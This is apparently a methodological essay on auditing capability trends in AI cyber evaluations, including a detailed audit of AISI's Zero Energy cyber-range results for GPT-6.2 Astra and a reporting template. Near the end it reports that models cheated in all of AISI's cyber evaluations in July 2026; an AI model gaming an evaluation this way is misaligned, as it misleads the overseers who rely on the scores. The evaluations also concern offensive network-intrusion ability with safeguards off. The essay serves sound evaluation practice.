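The next check is to repeat the regression without each operator in turn. In the earlier worked example, three operators tested models A and B, and a bridge run reduced the ratio from a raw 4.5 to 1.5. Dropping either operator 1 or operator 3 leaves the ratio at 1.5. Dropping operator 2 makes the calculation impossible, because only she tested both models. The whole result depends on her, which a reader couldn't tell from the ratio and its interval.

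In a full rotation, every operator has equal weight, so losing any one of them doesn't invalidate the result. But the average can shift only slightly when an operator is dropped, even if that operator's result is far from the others. With four operators, dropping one moves the average log ratio by only a third of the distance between that operator's log ratio and the average. Each operator's ratio is therefore worth publishing as well.

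Tools need the same treatment. In the worked example, the evaluator can drop the old tool and still get 1.5, but dropping the new tool removes every result for model B.

Evaluators should also check how much the trend depends on the token budget. AISI found that models solved about 8% of its cyber tasks only when it raised the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Crosley's *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* quotes a later AISI analysis in which the trend in the length of cyber tasks that models can complete was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens per task than at 2.5 million. In February 2026, AISI estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months at the 2.5-million-token limit. A 60% steeper slope would shorten that to about 2.9 months. An evaluator who has logged the effort at each success can recalculate the trend at any smaller budget without rerunning anything.

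### The raw and standardised series, step by step

Readers should be able to see which correction changed the result, so the table shows the worked example fitted with different sets of terms. Each fit uses all five scores, including the bridge run.

| Terms in the regression | Model B's yield relative to A's |
|---|---|
| Model only | 3.4 |
| Model and operator | 1.8 |
| Model and tool | 2.25 |
| Model, operator and tool | 1.5 |

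The first ratio is 3.4 instead of 4.5 because A's average now includes the bridge run. The apparent size of each correction depends on which is applied first. Correcting for operators first divides the ratio by about 1.9, but correcting for them after the tool divides it by only 1.5. The better operators mostly used the newer tool, so whichever correction comes first also removes part of the other's effect. The evaluator should report both orders, or at least choose one before seeing the results.

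A correction that changes the ratio greatly needs strong evidence. Here, the tool correction relies on one bridge run by one person.

### How much unmeasured drift would erase the trend

Some drift may remain after all the corrections. The evaluator can't measure it, but can calculate how fast it would have to be to explain the whole trend. If a standardised yield score rises by a factor R over m months, the monthly growth in efficiency that would erase the rise is:

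**drift bound = R^(1/m) − 1**

| Standardised rise over 12 months | Monthly efficiency growth that would erase it |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 3.4% |
| 2 times | 5.9% |
| 3 times | 9.6% |
| 5 times | 14.4% |

A twofold rise therefore disappears if the testers became about 6% more efficient every month in ways that the regression missed. Smaller gains can still make the rise statistically doubtful. If the rise has a 95% interval of 1.3 to 3.1, missed efficiency gains of 2.2% a month bring the lower end down to 1.

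For a resistance score, the direction reverses, so testers would have to become about 5.6% less efficient each month to produce a false doubling.

Whether a given rate of drift is plausible depends on what the evaluator has already measured. If a bridge run covers the whole year and its link factor is uncertain by a factor of 1.5 either way, efficiency could still have grown by 3.4% a month more than the correction assumes. That much drift would reduce a twofold estimate to 1.3, which is still above 1.

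Efficiency can also rise suddenly. In two weeks of work on a scaffold, AISI raised successes per token almost eightfold at one success rate, which is more than enough to account for a fivefold rise. It therefore helps to state the bound as a total factor too, so readers can compare it with known improvements in tools.

### An audit of the Zero Energy result

GPT-6.2 Astra took over Zero Energy, a simulated company network, at a median cost of $168. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would do this, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The main results are in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) and the press coverage of it.

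| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber safeguards | Off | Off | Off |
| Runs solved | None | 11 of 11 completed | 12 of 12 |
| Median time per solve | – | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost per solve | – | $429 | $168 |

#### Whether the conditions matched

AISI disabled the safeguards of all three models, so safeguards can't explain the differences. It also ran every test without internet access, as Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

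The scaffold and the token limit matter more. Help Net Security's account gives neither, so a reader should confirm in AISI's technical report that both were the same before crediting the model with the lower cost. The two Astra models differ in median cost by a factor of 2.6, which is also the drift bound for this comparison. AISI's earlier scaffold work produced a much larger gain, so if AISI improved the scaffold between the two tests, the improvement could account for the whole gap.

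The token limit could also change the success rates. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, so with a limit of 50 million, at least six of its 12 solves would have counted as failures. Its tokens cost about $2.30 per million on average. If GPT-6 Astra's tokens cost the same, its median solve used about 187 million. AISI's April test of Claude Mythos Preview, on an earlier network, had a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, according to a calculation Crosley quotes. Under that limit, GPT-6 Astra would have failed most of its runs, and the step from GPT-6 to GPT-6.2 would have looked like a sudden jump in ability.

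The same caution applies to GPT-5.6 Sol. Luck can't explain its failures. Even if it had only three attempts, the chance that all three failures would be Sol's and none GPT-6.2 Astra's, if the two were equally able, is 1 in 455. But Sol's failures don't show how large the gap is. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose Sol failed all ten of its attempts, each using 100 million tokens. By the rule of three, it would need an average of at least 333 million tokens per solve. At a constant success rate, GPT-6.2 Astra's median of 73.1 million tokens corresponds to an average of about 105 million, so the two models might differ by a factor of only three.

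#### What the hours and dollars measure

The newer Astra was 2.8 times faster and 2.6 times cheaper. Both models cost between $10 and $11 per hour of running time, so the lower cost mostly reflects the shorter running time and is hardly a separate finding.

The hours may also partly reflect the load on the provider's service. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI tested the model from 10 to 13 November. Those four days contain 96 hours, but the 12 runs must have taken at least 124 hours in total, so some of them overlapped and may have slowed each other down.

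The dollar figures use public prices, as Diario TI reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, so a price difference between the models would change the ratio. The method of pricing tokens also matters. Crosley discusses an estimate of $12,500 for a 100-million-token run by Claude Mythos Preview, calculated by charging every token at the output rate. AISI later put a run of that length at roughly $85 for a model in Anthropic's Opus 4 series. The models differ in price, but Crosley's point is that charging every token as output gives an upper limit rather than the actual cost.

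Several headlines used the fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Comparing that run with GPT-6 Astra's median would make the speed-up look eightfold instead of 2.8-fold. The fastest of 12 runs also tends to be faster than the fastest of six, so the fastest run is a poor basis for a trend.

Even the ratio of medians is imprecise with so few runs. The gap between the fastest and the median run suggests a standard deviation of about 0.65 on the log scale. If run times are roughly lognormal and vary this much for both models, the 95% interval for the 2.8-fold speed-up is about 1.4 to 5.4. An infrastructure problem also cut short a twelfth GPT-6 Astra run. Leaving it out doesn't bias the median if it stopped early, but if it had already lasted 60 hours, the true median is probably somewhat above 42.6 hours.

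#### "A floor, not a ceiling"

Diario TI reports that AISI describes its findings as a floor and not a ceiling. That is reasonable for each model's ability on this network, because better elicitation might improve the results. It also makes the measured effort an upper bound, so a typical solve by GPT-6.2 Astra should cost no more than about $168, and might cost less with a better setup.

A ratio of two such figures can overstate or understate the improvement. If more tuning cut GPT-6 Astra's cost to $150 and GPT-6.2 Astra's to $140, the 2.6-fold improvement would shrink to 7%, but it would grow if the tuning cut only the newer model's cost. We therefore can't tell from AISI's caveat whether the measured progress is too high or too low.

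It doesn't extend to real company networks either. The task was easier because a setup error gave the models more internal access than AISI intended, nobody was watching for intruders, and one standard Windows protection was off. The comparison between models can still hold if every run had these flaws, but the $168 cost may not apply to a network without them.

#### Why the earlier networks don't extend the series

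AISI has also published results for The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a weakly defended network. Claude Mythos Preview solved it in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 of 12 isn't directly comparable, because it comes from a network with stronger defences and perhaps a different token limit. In a trend line through all three results, the harder network makes the slope too flat, while a higher token limit would make it too steep.

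cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”, cel mai dificil test* quotes AISI's broader conclusion that the results are evidence of substantial progress but need careful interpretation. AISI seems right that capability has improved. A model that always solves the harder network is very probably more capable than one that fails the easier network in four attempts out of ten, unless its budget was far larger. But we can't infer a rate of progress from this comparison.

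To calculate a rate between the two networks, AISI would need results from some of the same models on both. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, so its results can give only a lower bound on how much harder that network is. GPT-6 Astra would be more useful. If it solved The Last Ones for $43, an invented figure, solving Zero Energy with it would cost about ten times as much. Results from a second model would show whether the factor is similar for others. Success rates would be less useful than costs because GPT-6 Astra may solve both networks every time.

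In the next version of Zero Energy, AISI plans to correct the setup error and test two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside. It will then need another link between the old and new versions. Running both Astra models on the new version would provide that link and keep the current results useful.

Irregular's tests are better evidence of the size of the improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, because both models had some successes and some failures on the same tasks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the average success rate on a set of multi-stage attack scenarios rose from 27% to 59%, which multiplies the odds of success by 3.9. On tasks involving real software and hardware, the odds rose by a factor of about 10 for easy challenges, 2.4 for medium ones and 3.1 for hard ones. These results agree with AISI's on the direction of the change, but its size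 depends heavily on the tasks. Sol also did slightly better on the hard challenges (17%) than on the easy ones (14%), so either the samples are small or the labels don't match how difficult the challenges are for that model.

### A reporting template

The template below contains what a reader would need to repeat such an audit. The estimand is the exact quantity a score is meant to estimate. The example entries describe an invented comparison of two models released a year apart.

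| Item | What to report | Example entry |
|---|---|---|
| Estimand | Quantity, unit and success rule | Tasks solved per $100 at January 2026 prices, counting cheating as failure |
| Reference condition | Operators, tools, tasks, budget and safeguards | Third version of the task set, new scaffold, 50 million tokens per run, no human help, safeguards off |
| Effort distribution | Median, spread and extremes for each model | Newer model's cost per solved run: median $12, middle half $7 to $22, highest $60 |
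| Censored runs | Number, effort spent and reason for stopping | 31 of 400 runs: 24 reached the token limit and 7 ended in outages |
| Operators and tools by model | Number of runs in every combination | Older model: 100 runs in the old scaffold and 100 in the new. Newer model: 200 in the new |
| Bridge runs | Models, dates and link factor with interval | Older model in the new scaffold: 1.5 (1.2 to 1.9) |
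| Raw and adjusted series | Every step between them, with intervals | Raw ratio 3.0, adjusted ratio 2.0 (1.3 to 3.1) |
| Drift bound | Rate that erases the estimate, and rate that brings the interval down to no change | 5.9% and 2.2% a month |

The success rule needs to cover cheating because cheating is common. AISI found it in all its cyber capability evaluations in July 2026. AISI has released a tool that adds runs where results are uncertain and stops where they are precise. An evaluator who uses such a tool should publish the stopping rule, since the number of runs then depends on the results.

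The results of the earlier checks, including the failed ones, belong next to the table, along with a note of any outside control over the text. For example, METR states at the top of its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post.

### What to publish when the conditions don't overlap

Sometimes the evaluator tested the old model only with the old tool and the new model only with the new tool, and can no longer run either model. The evaluator should then publish a range instead of an adjusted number, and say which assumption produces each end of the range.

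In the worked example without its bridge run, the model and tool together raise the yield by a factor of 2.25. If the evaluator is confident that the new tool is at least as good as the old one and at most twice as good, the model's own factor lies between 1.1 and 2.25. If the tool could be up to eight times as good, as AISI's scaffold once was, the range is 0.3 to 2.25, and the evaluator can't tell whether the newer model is better or worse.

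These ranges allow only for the unknown tool effect. To include sampling error as well, the lower end should start from the bottom of the interval for the 2.25, and the upper end from the top. The midpoint has no special status, and printing it would invite readers to treat it as the estimate. METR did something similar with GPT-5.6 Sol, publishing a separate time horizon for each treatment of cheating.
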